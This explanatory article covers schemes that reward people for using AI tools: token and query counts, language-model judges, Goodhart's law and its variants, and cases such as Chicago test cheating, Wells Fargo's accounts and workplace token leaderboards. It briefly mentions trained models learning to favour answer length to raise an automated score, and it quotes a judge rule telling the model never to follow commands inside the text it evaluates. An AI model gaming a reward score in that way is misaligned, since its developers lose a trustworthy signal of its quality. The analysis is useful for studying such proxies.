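# Rewarding the Use of AI Systems: Usage Measures, Automated Judges and the Gaming of Incentives

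## The parts of a scheme that pays for AI use

A usage-based reward scheme gives people money, status or credit, or spares them a penalty, based on how much they use a system. Employers, app makers and online platforms now run such schemes for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models, which read and produce text. The rewards are often modest. *The 'Carrot' Approach to AI* (2025), an article from Korn Ferry, a consulting firm that advises on pay, describes a pharmaceutical company that gives gift cards to workers who experiment with AI and a technology company that awards points staff can exchange for appliances or concert tickets.

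The usual argument for paying employees to use AI is that they spend time now learning an unfamiliar tool, while the long-term benefit goes to the organisation. Berndt and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, the registered plan for a trial with engineers at a large manufacturer. A payment shares some of the benefit with the employee. The employer wants better work or useful skill, but both are hard to observe, so the payment depends on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

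Most schemes follow the same steps. A person uses the system, and the software logs the use. The organiser uses the log to compute a number, the usage measure. In some schemes, an automated judge then decides whether a particular use deserves its reward. The person then receives the reward or avoids a penalty. Finally, people change what they do once they know what counts.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, observed nearly all of these parts at a Chinese medical-device company with roughly 5,000 employees outside production. The company's AI assistant stored the text and time of every query and showed each employee a running monthly count. From April 2025 the company required 200 queries a month. Employees got a warning the first time they missed the target and a fine of RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated misses. No judge assessed the queries, so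 a repeated question counted as much as a new one. Employees adapted to the target, and most of those who used the assistant stopped at or before 220 queries. A designer can't decide in advance how employees will adapt, and Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to lose its worth once it becomes a target, applies at this step.

### Tokens, queries and agents

Designers tend to count what the software already records. Language models process text in tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. The company counts the tokens a user sends (input) and the tokens the model generates (output), and can price the two differently. Before answering, its reasoning models also generate tokens that the user never sees. OpenAI bills these as output, so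 a short visible reply can have a large token count. The counts come back with the response (a sample in OpenAI's billing help shows 13 input tokens, 7 output tokens and 20 in total), so an employer who wants a token measure has to build almost nothing.

A query, or prompt, is one message from a person to the system. A session is one sitting and may include many queries. Berndt and colleagues planned to count both per week, along with how many of the tool's three kinds of feature an engineer tried and whether the engineer still used it weekly in the final month. They planned separate measures of productivity, such as compile errors and the time between compilations. These make it possible to detect a rise in use that brings no rise in output, which query counts alone cannot show.

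Agents complicate all of these counts. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself in many steps, often using tools such as a code editor, and it can start other agents for parts of the job. A student who writes and revises an essay with a chatbot may use 10,000 tokens. In The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening*, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, put the use of a single agent running full time at 700 million tokens a week, which is 70,000 times as many. The person in charge of the agent may type very little, so a query count would barely register this use. According to *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026), employers took token counts as a sign of how much someone used AI at work, and this is the background to the habit of consuming as many tokens as possible to look productive.

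### How a language model acts as a judge

None of these numbers separates a customer proposal from a joke typed to fill a quota. A manager could read the logs, but not millions of them, so a designer may give the reading to a second language model. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the field, write such a judge as a function, which in simplified form is

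R = P(X, C)

Here X is the item or items being evaluated, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps some worked examples), P is the language model's evaluation, and R is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written reason. The judge gives an absolute assessment if X contains one item, picks the better of two, and ranks three or more. A scheme that pays by the session mostly needs absolute assessments, because it has to decide the reward for each session separately.

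A model can serve as a judge without being retrained. The designer writes the criteria in ordinary language and puts the item to be judged underneath. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that gives the model the role of expert evaluator, asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and requires the reply to give the reasoning first and then a whole number. Another version supplies a reference answer, which helps on factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Ordinary software can then extract the number from the reply and compare it with a threshold.

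Gong and colleagues built a judge of AI use along these lines, for their research and not for anyone's pay. They gave DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a Chinese language model, one employee query at a time, together with the employee's position, branch and department and the firm's line of business. The instructions set out three categories:

- clearly work-related, for anything tied to the employee's duties or the firm's operations
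- generic or weakly work-related, such as a general question about spreadsheets
- personal or off-task, such as a request for a groom's wedding speech

The instructions also told the model to classify the message and never follow commands inside it, a sensible precaution when the person being judged writes the text. The model replied with a single machine-readable line containing five entries: whether the query concerned work (yes or no), a relevance score from 1 to 10, the category, the type of request, and a clarity score. The researchers found exact repeats by matching text, without a language model. A payment rule could easily be added to this output, such as a reward for every new query with a relevance score of at least 5.

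KPMG, the accounting and advisory firm, and the University of Texas at Austin used OpenAI's o1 model as a judge to evaluate the conversations behind 1.4 million prompts from 2,500 KPMG employees, Digital Today reported. About 90% of the staff used AI regularly, but only 5% counted as advanced users in the analysis. A simple activity count would have missed that gap, which is a fair argument for using a judge. Rally, a platform that pays people for promotional posts, already bases payments on such assessments. Several language models assess each creator's work for sentiment, brand fit and quality, and they must agree before a payment goes out automatically, according to The Defiant, a news site.

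To validate a reward, the judge decides whether a particular piece of use, such as a session, counts. Checking the judge means comparing its verdicts with trustworthy labels, usually from people. Al Masoud and colleagues call this meta-evaluation. Rally's models validate rewards. Gong and colleagues checked a model by having three people label 1,000 randomly chosen queries and comparing the majority label with the model's. They found high agreement. Validation is easy to mistake for checking, because a scheme can validate a million sessions that nobody has checked and still have orderly payment records.

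### Subsidies, rewards, mandates and pay for results

Companies and newspapers use these words loosely for arrangements that pull on people in different ways.

A subsidy lowers the price of using AI. Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm quoted in The Indian Express, said he probably spends more than his salary on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and his employer pays the bill. Cheap tokens may well encourage waste, but a pointless query earns the user nothing unless something else, such as a ranking, treats high spending as an achievement.

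A reward for use pays people for using the system. Shoosmiths, a British law firm, promised to add £1m to its staff bonus pool if its staff sent one million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a financial year, the Law Gazette reported. The firm estimated that four uses per person per working day would comfortably pass the target. That is £1 a prompt, but the whole staff shares the pool, so one more prompt adds almost nothing to the sender's own bonus. Paying people for each session gives them a much stronger incentive to use the system.

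Subsidies and rewards can be hard to tell apart in practice. In February 2026 Alibaba said it would give users of its Qwen app three billion yuan (about $430 million) in digital "red envelopes", a traditional form of cash gift, following similar campaigns by Tencent and Baidu. Registered users got daily chances at the money, and activity within an app, such as discussing the holiday with its chatbot, could earn them more chances, according to AFP's *Chinese tech giants trade cash for AI buzz* (2026). Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) calls these giveaways subsidies, but the extra chances for chatting are also a reward for use, because they pay users for having a conversation rather than making it cheaper.

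A mandate with a penalty sets a minimum amount of use and penalizes people who fall short, as the medical-device company's rule does. An employee who has already had a warning can avoid a fine of RMB 200 by making 200 queries. That averages RMB 1 a query, but the employee avoids the fine only by reaching the 200th, and the 201st earns nothing. A mandate therefore gives people a reason to reach the minimum but not to exceed it, whereas a per-session reward pays for every additional session. Both are usage-based reward schemes because the usage measure determines what a person gains or loses.

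A reward for results does not depend on how much an employee uses AI. Omnisend, a marketing-software company based in Lithuania, gives quarterly raises to employees who can show that their use of AI saved meaningful time or money, improved business outcomes, or produced a way of working that colleagues adopted. *Reward or threat?* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that just over half of the company's 246 employees qualified in the first quarter, for raises of 2% to 4%. The finance team earned a raise by automating up to 85% of an invoicing process, when its original goal was 36%.

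Mirka Kowalczuk, an adviser at Korn Ferry, favours paying for outcomes in this way because an employee could ask an AI anything and it would still count as usage. Her objection is sound, but outcomes are hard to measure. Omnisend leaves the judgement to each employee's manager, and its chief executive, Rytis Lauris, told Lazzaro that measuring the effect of AI is "honestly really difficult". Product managers were particularly hard to assess because other people carry out their plans. Queries are easy to count, which probably explains much of their appeal as a measure.

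### Who receives the reward

Employees are the most familiar recipients, but members of the public can be paid too, as with the red envelopes. Yupp, a website that showed answers from several AI models side by side, charged users credits for prompts and gave credits back when they rated the answers. Some users could turn credits into cash. Yupp had signed up 1.3 million people before it announced its closure on 31 March 2026, according to Nico's newsletter article *Paid to use AI*. It funded the payouts by selling the feedback to AI companies. Payouts involved a scratch card, and two equally useful pieces of feedback could earn very different sums, as Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* observed.

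The provider, whoever runs the model and sells its answers, is a less obvious recipient. Billing by the token already pays providers according to use. *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a network in which many independent operators answer users' queries. Evaluator models score each answer from 0 to 10, the network combines the scores, and an operator's reward depends on the combined score and the cost of producing the answer. The scores measure the quality of the answer, not whether the user had a good reason to ask.

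The last possible recipient is the model itself, during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The score is called a reward, though no money is involved and the model need not want anything. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a model that compares an answer with the known correct one and whose verdict can serve as this kind of reward. The process is similar to the one at the medical-device company, except that the developer adjusts the model instead of employees changing their habits.

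### A worked scheme

In a hypothetical scheme, a firm pays a worker $0.50 for every accepted AI session. Some sessions are genuine, meaning the worker does them because they serve the firm's goal. These include learning and honest experiments. Others are filler, done only to collect the reward.

| | Genuine session | Filler session |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if accepted | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost of the worker's effort | $0.30 | $0.05 |
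| Worker's gain if accepted | $0.20 | $0.45 |
| Value to the firm | $2.00 | $0 |
| Firm's gain if accepted | $1.50 | −$0.50 |
| Share the judge accepts | 90% | 20% |

In this example, the worker has 40 genuine occasions to use AI each month and room for 200 sessions in all. The worker takes the genuine occasions first, then uses the remaining room for filler as long as filler pays. The example leaves out what the firm spends on the AI system itself.

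Suppose the firm runs the scheme without the judge and pays for every session. The worker completes 40 genuine sessions and 160 filler sessions. The firm pays 200 × $0.50 = $100 and receives 40 × $2 = $80 of value, a loss of $20. The worker gains 40 × $0.20 = $8 from the genuine sessions and 160 × $0.45 = $72 from the filler, for a total of $80.

Without a scheme, a worker who weighed only effort against pay would skip even the genuine sessions, because each takes $0.30 worth of effort and earns nothing, and the firm would gain nothing. If the firm could pay for only the 40 genuine sessions, it would spend $20 and come out $60 ahead. So the firm has a good reason to pay for use, but the filler sessions more than cancel that gain. The firm breaks even at 120 filler sessions, three for every genuine one.

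The assumption that the worker keeps the genuine sessions is generous. A filler session nets the worker $0.45 and a genuine one $0.20, so a worker who cared only about money would make all 200 sessions filler and gain $90 instead of $80. The firm would then pay $100 for nothing, and its usage report would still show 200 sessions.

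## Four ways a rewarded measure and its goal come apart

Filler sessions can stop a usage measure from reflecting the goal, but this can also happen when everyone acts in good faith. Three formulations of this problem are in use today, and people often treat them as interchangeable. The two older ones date from the 1970s.

The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated his law in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a regularity can be real, rather than a chance correlation, and still depend on the institutions that existed when someone collected the data. Suppose an employer notices that its most productive staff send the most queries to an AI assistant. That may well be true, but the pattern arose when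 nobody was rewarded for sending queries.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the auditing of British universities. Goodhart wrote that relationships between quantities tend to fail, while Strathern's version covers any measure and allows no exceptions. The problem persists in universities. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who fit their research topics to what they think journals want and managers who respond strategically to student satisfaction systems. Some of these people are acting defensively, trying to survive in a demanding system.

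Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, probably described this problem before Goodhart. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) at a conference in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell was therefore concerned with damage to the activity as well as the number. A school that drills pupils for a test may end up with worse teaching as well as a misleading score. Because the law treats corruption as a matter of degree, it suggests that offering a gift card should do less harm than threatening dismissal.

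None of the three explains how the connection between a measure and its goal breaks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In all four, the statistical relationship between the measure and the goal collapses when someone optimizes for the measure.

### Noise at the top of the ranking

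Regressional divergence occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model is

M = G + noise

where M is the measure, G is the goal, and the noise is random with a bell-shaped distribution. People with a very high M usually have a high G, but they also tend to have had noise in their favour. An employee might top a company leaderboard for tokens because of valuable work, or because one task that month happened to involve very long documents.

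Suppose useful work and noise vary equally across employees and are independent of each other. Employees who score 30 points above the mean on the measure will then average only 15 points above the mean in useful work. If the noise changes independently each month, averaging scores over four months cuts the noise's variance to a quarter, and a score 30 points above the mean then corresponds, on average, to useful work 24 points above the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of divergence as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, treats it as the easiest kind to correct, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on evidence, can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score.

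That correction assumes that very large errors are rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimizing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. A long tail makes harm more likely. Token counts probably have a long tail, because agents use far more tokens than chat conversations do. The top of a token ranking may therefore reflect who left agents running more than who did good work.

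### Moderate use and extreme use

Extremal divergence occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A designer may have fitted a simple rule to limited data, such as a straight line when the relationship is really a curve. Or the relationship may change at some threshold, as when an instrument starts to read too low because the wind exceeds what it can withstand.

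The worked scheme has a threshold of this sort, at the worker's 40 genuine sessions a month. A firm that studied only people with 40 sessions or fewer would find that each session produced exactly $2 of value. It would predict $400 from 200 sessions but get only $80. A conscientious employee could produce the same shortfall without cheating, by trying AI on 160 unsuitable tasks and learning nothing from them.

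More observations of moderate use wouldn't reveal the threshold, because they all lie below it. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional divergence to interpolation, which estimates values within the observed range, and extremal divergence to extrapolation, which estimates values beyond it. The change at the threshold can be sharp, so a designer will find it harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

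### Skilled people use more AI

Regressional and extremal divergence can arise when a designer just uses the measure to select people, for example by promoting the heaviest users. Causal divergence arises only when the designer intervenes to change a measure that is correlated with the goal, and the goal does not change with it.

Capable employees may send more queries because they see more uses for the assistant. In that case, skill causes both the good work and the queries, and ordering employees to send more queries raises the count without improving their skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an automated score, gives a similar example about answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to favour length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

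Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where a designer can intervene, each with a counterpart in AI use. The designer can act on a shared cause of the goal and the measure, for instance by training everyone in AI skills. This may do a lot of good, but the remaining differences in query counts will reflect skill less than before. The designer can also act on a step between the goal and the measure. If skilled people send more queries because they open the assistant more often, opening it automatically at login could raise everyone's count without making anyone more skilled. Or the designer can change the measure directly, for instance by counting automatic email summaries as sessions.

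Practice may also build skill. Usage logs can't show whether use leads to skill, skill leads to use, or both. An employer could find out by encouraging use in a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's later work with everyone else's.

### When people work on the measure

Adversarial divergence involves someone whose goals differ from the designer's, and it can happen without any reward. A software seller who knows that firms choose AI tools by their number of active users might count everyone whose computer runs the tool in the background as active. Manheim and Garrabrant think this kind of anticipation most closely matches Campbell's law.

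If the designer offers an incentive, they call the result a cobra effect and model it as

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M

The reward makes the person want to raise the designer's measure, M, in addition to whatever they already wanted, but it doesn't make them want the designer's goal. The person then looks for something that raises M and that the designer overlooked or assumed would stay constant, such as a script that sends queries overnight. People can also exploit noise, extremes or causal gaps that already exist, so the adversarial kind often works through one of the other three.

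The name comes from a story about colonial Delhi. British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras, residents bred cobras for the money, and the breeders released the snakes when the payments ended. There is little historical evidence for the story, according to The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), and Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces how an allegation became a textbook example.

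The Madras government began paying two annas (threepence) per venomous snake in 1872. The monthly count rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later, and the year's payments came to £15,728. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. That September a newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding snakes, but doubted it because wild snakes were so plentiful. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the Bombay government that breeding snakes for the reward was "highly improbable". The Friends of Snakes Society, which rescues snakes and wants people to drop the term "cobra effect", found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. The society isn't neutral, but it cites dated documents, including one from a medical official who supported bounties and still thought breeding would never be profitable.

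The Hanoi case is better documented. In 1902 the city's French rulers feared that rats in the new sewers would spread plague, and they offered a few cents for each rat. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), the historian Michael Vann told Gilbert that they asked for tails because nobody at city hall wanted thousands of carcasses. A tail showed that someone had caught a rat but didn't prove that the rat was dead. After about three months, officials found tailless rats running around outside the city. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that local people were farming rats, cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed, while smugglers brought in more from across northern Vietnam.

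The accounts of rat farms and smuggling look well founded, but the peak in recorded kills is poor evidence of how many tails came from them. Vann started with an archive file of roughly 100 daily forms, which show kills rising from a few hundred a day to more than 20,000, then falling to zero. The file didn't explain these numbers, so he reconstructed events from other archives, memoirs and medical records. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, based on one of his talks, credits the peak of 20,114 to hired rat catchers, before the authorities opened the tail bounty to everyone.

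### Chicago's test scores

Schools offer much better data, because tests record pupils' answers to each question. Chicago's public schools had long used a multiple-choice test, mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. In 1996 new management attached consequences to the results. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and the district could then close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in three grades had to reach minimum scores to move up a year.

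Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for teachers or administrators who had altered answer sheets or otherwise supplied answers. They combined two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a class's scores one year, followed by unusually little growth, or a fall, the next. The second was an improbable pattern of answers, such as half a weak class giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. Either sign can occur without cheating, but honest classrooms rarely show both. From the number of classrooms that showed both, beyond the few expected without cheating, they estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

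Cheating also responded to the incentives. On the strictest definition, about 1.1% of results looked suspicious, counting each class in each subject as one result. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, meaning weaker than about five in six, the probation rule raised the likelihood of a suspicious result by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by roughly 0.65. Classrooms one standard deviation above average, where teachers had little to fear from either rule, showed no significant change. Suspicious results became more likely in the weaker classrooms even though the district did not reconstitute any elementary school on probation during the period and the promotion rule did not affect teachers' pay.

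In spring 2002 the district let the researchers test their method. It retested over 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers.

| Classrooms | Reading gain, 2001 to 2002 | Change on reading retest | Maths gain, 2001 to 2002 | Change on maths retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
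| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

The excess gains almost disappeared in the classrooms under suspicion, while the gains under apparently good teachers held up except for a small drop in maths. That drop is expected from regressional divergence, since the researchers had picked these classes partly for their high scores, some of which must have been partly due to luck. Scores in randomly chosen classes fell by 2.3 points.

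The same reward probably also produced causal divergence. Jacob and Levitt cite earlier studies in which schools shifted attention away from untested subjects. A pupil drilled in the tested material may earn a higher score honestly without gaining the general education the score is meant to indicate. A retest would not detect this, because the pupil would do well again. Chicago's results thus reflect luck, narrow teaching and fraud, and a retest detects only the fraud well.

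### Wells Fargo's accounts

Wells Fargo, an American bank, set sales goals and paid bonuses to increase the number of products each customer held. Customers who trust a bank and need its services may well hold several products, so the number could be a reasonable proxy for a good relationship. But selling someone an unwanted account raises the number without creating the trust or the need. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020) summarises a statement of facts in which the bank admitted that employees encouraged customers to open accounts they neither wanted nor needed. Such sales required no forgery and are an example of causal divergence.

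According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016), Wells Fargo rewarded staff for new accounts that received money soon after opening. The deposit requirement seemed to guard against empty accounts, but thousands of employees met it by opening accounts without permission and briefly moving customers' own money into them. This practice was known inside the bank as "simulated funding".

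The bank's analysis of May 2011 to July 2015 found that customers may not have authorised 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applications for 565,443 credit cards. Only about 85,000 of the deposit accounts, or one in 18, incurred fees, so they brought the bank little fee income. The totals may include some genuine accounts. The bank settled with the Bureau in 2016 without admitting the Bureau's findings, but in 2020 it admitted to the Department of Justice that forgery and simulated funding had taken place between 2002 and 2016, and it paid $3 billion.

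Top managers of the retail bank knew about the gaming as early as 2002, but they blamed individual misconduct and kept the sales model. The bank terminated roughly 5,300 employees for improper sales practices from 2011 onwards, yet any replacements had sales targets too. Under pressure to hit those targets, some staff also changed customers' contact details, partly so that colleagues could not reach those customers for satisfaction surveys, which were an independent source of information about the goal.

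### Rewards for online activity

Many online schemes reward actions that take almost no effort and, unlike forging a signature, break no law. Hacktoberfest is an annual event run by DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, to encourage work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. In 2020 it offered a free T-shirt to people who submitted four pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code. Many participants sent trivial edits, such as an extra word in a project's description, and volunteers had to read and reject them. Within days, DigitalOcean changed the rules to count only pull requests to projects that had opted in. The evidence comes mostly from the volunteers' complaints, which are better evidence that people gamed the offer than of how many did.

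LooksRare is a marketplace for NFTs, which are unique digital items recorded on a public ledger. From its launch in January 2022, it gave traders its own crypto tokens in proportion to their daily trading volume. A person with two accounts could earn tokens by selling an item back and forth between them, which is known as wash trading. LooksRare charged a 2% fee, so a $1 million sale cost $20,000. If the sale earned tokens worth $30,000, the trader made $10,000 before other costs. CryptoSlam, a data company, attributed more than $8 billion of LooksRare's volume in its first weeks to wash trading. That total is an estimate, because the ledger shows that the trades happened, but whether one person controls both accounts has to be inferred.

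Paying only for confirmed results doesn't fully solve the problem either. Curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, started a bug bounty in 2019 that paid only for security flaws its maintainers had verified. Language models later made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reported that the share of submissions describing real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, which means the maintainers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. He ended the payments in January 2026. The percentages are Stenberg's own, and they don't separate the effect of AI from that of careless human reporters.

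Curl had paid for the right thing, and its skilled judges could reject nearly every false report, so the bounty budget was safe. But the false reports still took up the judges' time, because a person who can produce a report in a minute loses very little when it is rejected and may keep submitting as long as there is some chance of payment. Judges who rarely accept a false report can therefore still have far too many to read.

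### Why the kind matters

A designer who sees a measure drift from its goal may respond by collecting more data, which is easy when software already keeps the logs. This is the right response to regressional divergence, because averages over longer periods contain less noise. It helps with extremal divergence only if the new data cover the extreme range. A firm that has data only up to 40 sessions a month and wants to reward 200 needs to find out what happens between those levels, or cap the reward at the 40-session level.

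In cases of causal divergence, collecting more logs of voluntary use makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about its cause, so an experiment is more useful than a much larger set of logs.

Collecting more of the same data helps least against adversarial divergence, because the people being assessed produce the data and can change what they produce. In the worked scheme without a judge, a year of records would show 200 sessions every month, 160 of them filler, and there would be no noise to average out. Chicago's retest worked because it supplied information that teachers could not influence. Opportunity also mattered. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat than others, and cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classrooms, where it was harder because there were two versions of the test with different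 answers.

Statistical detection can help too, but it catches clumsy gaming more easily than careful gaming. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to test how often their method detected cheating. It caught just under 60% of cases when they corrected the same six consecutive answers for half a class, but only 34% when they scattered the corrections across the test. The teachers in their data had no reason to expect this kind of analysis, and anyone who has since read the paper knows not to leave a block of identical answers.

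## Workplace leaderboards, quotas and bonuses for using AI

Employers who reward AI use often know that staff can inflate a count. They accept some waste because they expect staff to ignore a useful tool otherwise. Spelled out, their case has four premises:

1. Access to AI doesn't bring use by itself.
2. Using AI builds skill with it.
3. That skill raises output.
4. Rewarded use is the kind that builds skill.

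The argument holds only if all four are true. For instance, if staff send prompts that teach them nothing, the employer pays for the prompts and gets only usage logs in return.

### Why access may not be enough

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Spending data fit this view. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) cites figures from the payments company Ramp, whose median business customer spends $136 per employee on AI each year, while customers at the 99th percentile spend almost $90,000. Huang and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research to investors, also spoke to people at more than 50 companies. At many of these, most employees spent far less than their limit.

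But a reward does not remove every cause of low use. Personal assistants at Shoosmiths, the law firm with the million-prompt bonus, used AI less than other staff, which chief executive David Jackson attributed to fear of losing their jobs, according to City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm’s bonus pot*. Others doubt the tool itself. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) cites research by DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, which found that about 30% of developers trust AI output little or not at all. Some of those developers may be right about their own tasks. An employer who pays them to use AI anyway is paying them to go against their professional judgement, and would probably learn more by asking what went wrong.

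### Practice or better models

The best large data set on what happens after people start using AI comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison because many who appeared not to use AI may have used it privately.

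The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, synchronous agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and asynchronous agents work alone on an assigned task. The main measure was the commit, a saved bundle of related code changes.

Developers who adopted agents wrote 90% more commits of their own than expected in weeks 11 to 20, and 109% more in weeks 21 to 30. Practice could explain this growth, but so could better models. Among people who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release, the gains fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply once Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. With the first autocomplete tool, whose model didn't change during the study period, the gain shrank from 61% in the first ten weeks to 36% in the last ten.

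Better models therefore explain the growth more convincingly than practice does, though practice may still help. Developers may learn most in the first few weeks, when a burst of experimentation hides any trend, and commits are a crude measure of skill.

Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* describes a study of 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers. The study found that less experienced programmers used AI more often, but experienced ones got nearly all the productivity gains. The valuable skill may be largely knowledge of programming, which a person can't pick up simply by sending more prompts.

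### More code than software

The claim that AI raises output has strong support if output means code, and much weaker support if it means finished software. Demirer and colleagues followed the gains through successive stages of production:

| Output of developers using all three generations of tools | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
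| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for asynchronous agents, because these agents can't release software directly. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, and commits still rose by about 140%, compared with 30% for releases.

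The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, so 0.25 is low. In a standard production formula with equal weights, which are chosen here for simplicity, that elasticity gives

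Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in, H is the human effort that turns it into software, and Y is the result. All three start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would lift Y no higher than 1.26. If H also rises by half, however, Y reaches 1.80. A firm in this position gains more by helping its reviewers than by rewarding its developers for still more code.

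Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen on all four since mid-2025, though only slightly on one. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and the data are consistent with both explanations. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which must be a large part of what engineers at Amazon or Meta produce.

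### DORA's qualified defence of counting

The developers in that study adopted AI for their own reasons, so their gains are weak evidence that people who use it to satisfy a manager would gain too. This makes the last premise, that rewarded use builds skill, the hardest to support.

Conaway, writing for DORA, presents a case for leaderboards. A team can't benefit from a tool it never tries, and a leaderboard is a fairly low-stakes way to get hesitant developers to experiment. The ranking may also help managers find people with unusually good methods, who can then teach their colleagues.

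Shopify, the e-commerce company, set up a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, checked what the top spenders were doing. He told *The Pulse* that the company later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also added an automatic cut-off for sudden jumps in spending, which caught agents running out of control and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems. Thawar found it more useful to look at whose tokens cost the most than at who used the most, because the people with expensive tokens tended to be doing in-depth work. This is one executive's account of his own scheme, but in it a manager uses the count to decide where to look, and a person then judges the work.

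Conaway still concludes that the drawbacks of token leaderboards largely outweigh the benefits. Developers can easily inflate a token count, and some reportedly keep their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues, which defeats the purpose of finding experts. DORA considers company-wide totals meaningless and individual scores harmful, and Conaway suggests measuring tokens by team, application or use case. Much of the evidence for the harms comes from newsletters and a podcast, not from DORA's own surveys. On the other hand, DORA is a Google programme, and Google sells AI, so it has no obvious commercial reason to discourage AI use.

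### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

A Meta employee independently built the most famous leaderboard on the company's internal network and named it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 token users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", according to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. The Information, a technology news site, revealed the leaderboard in April 2026 and reported that Meta's staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

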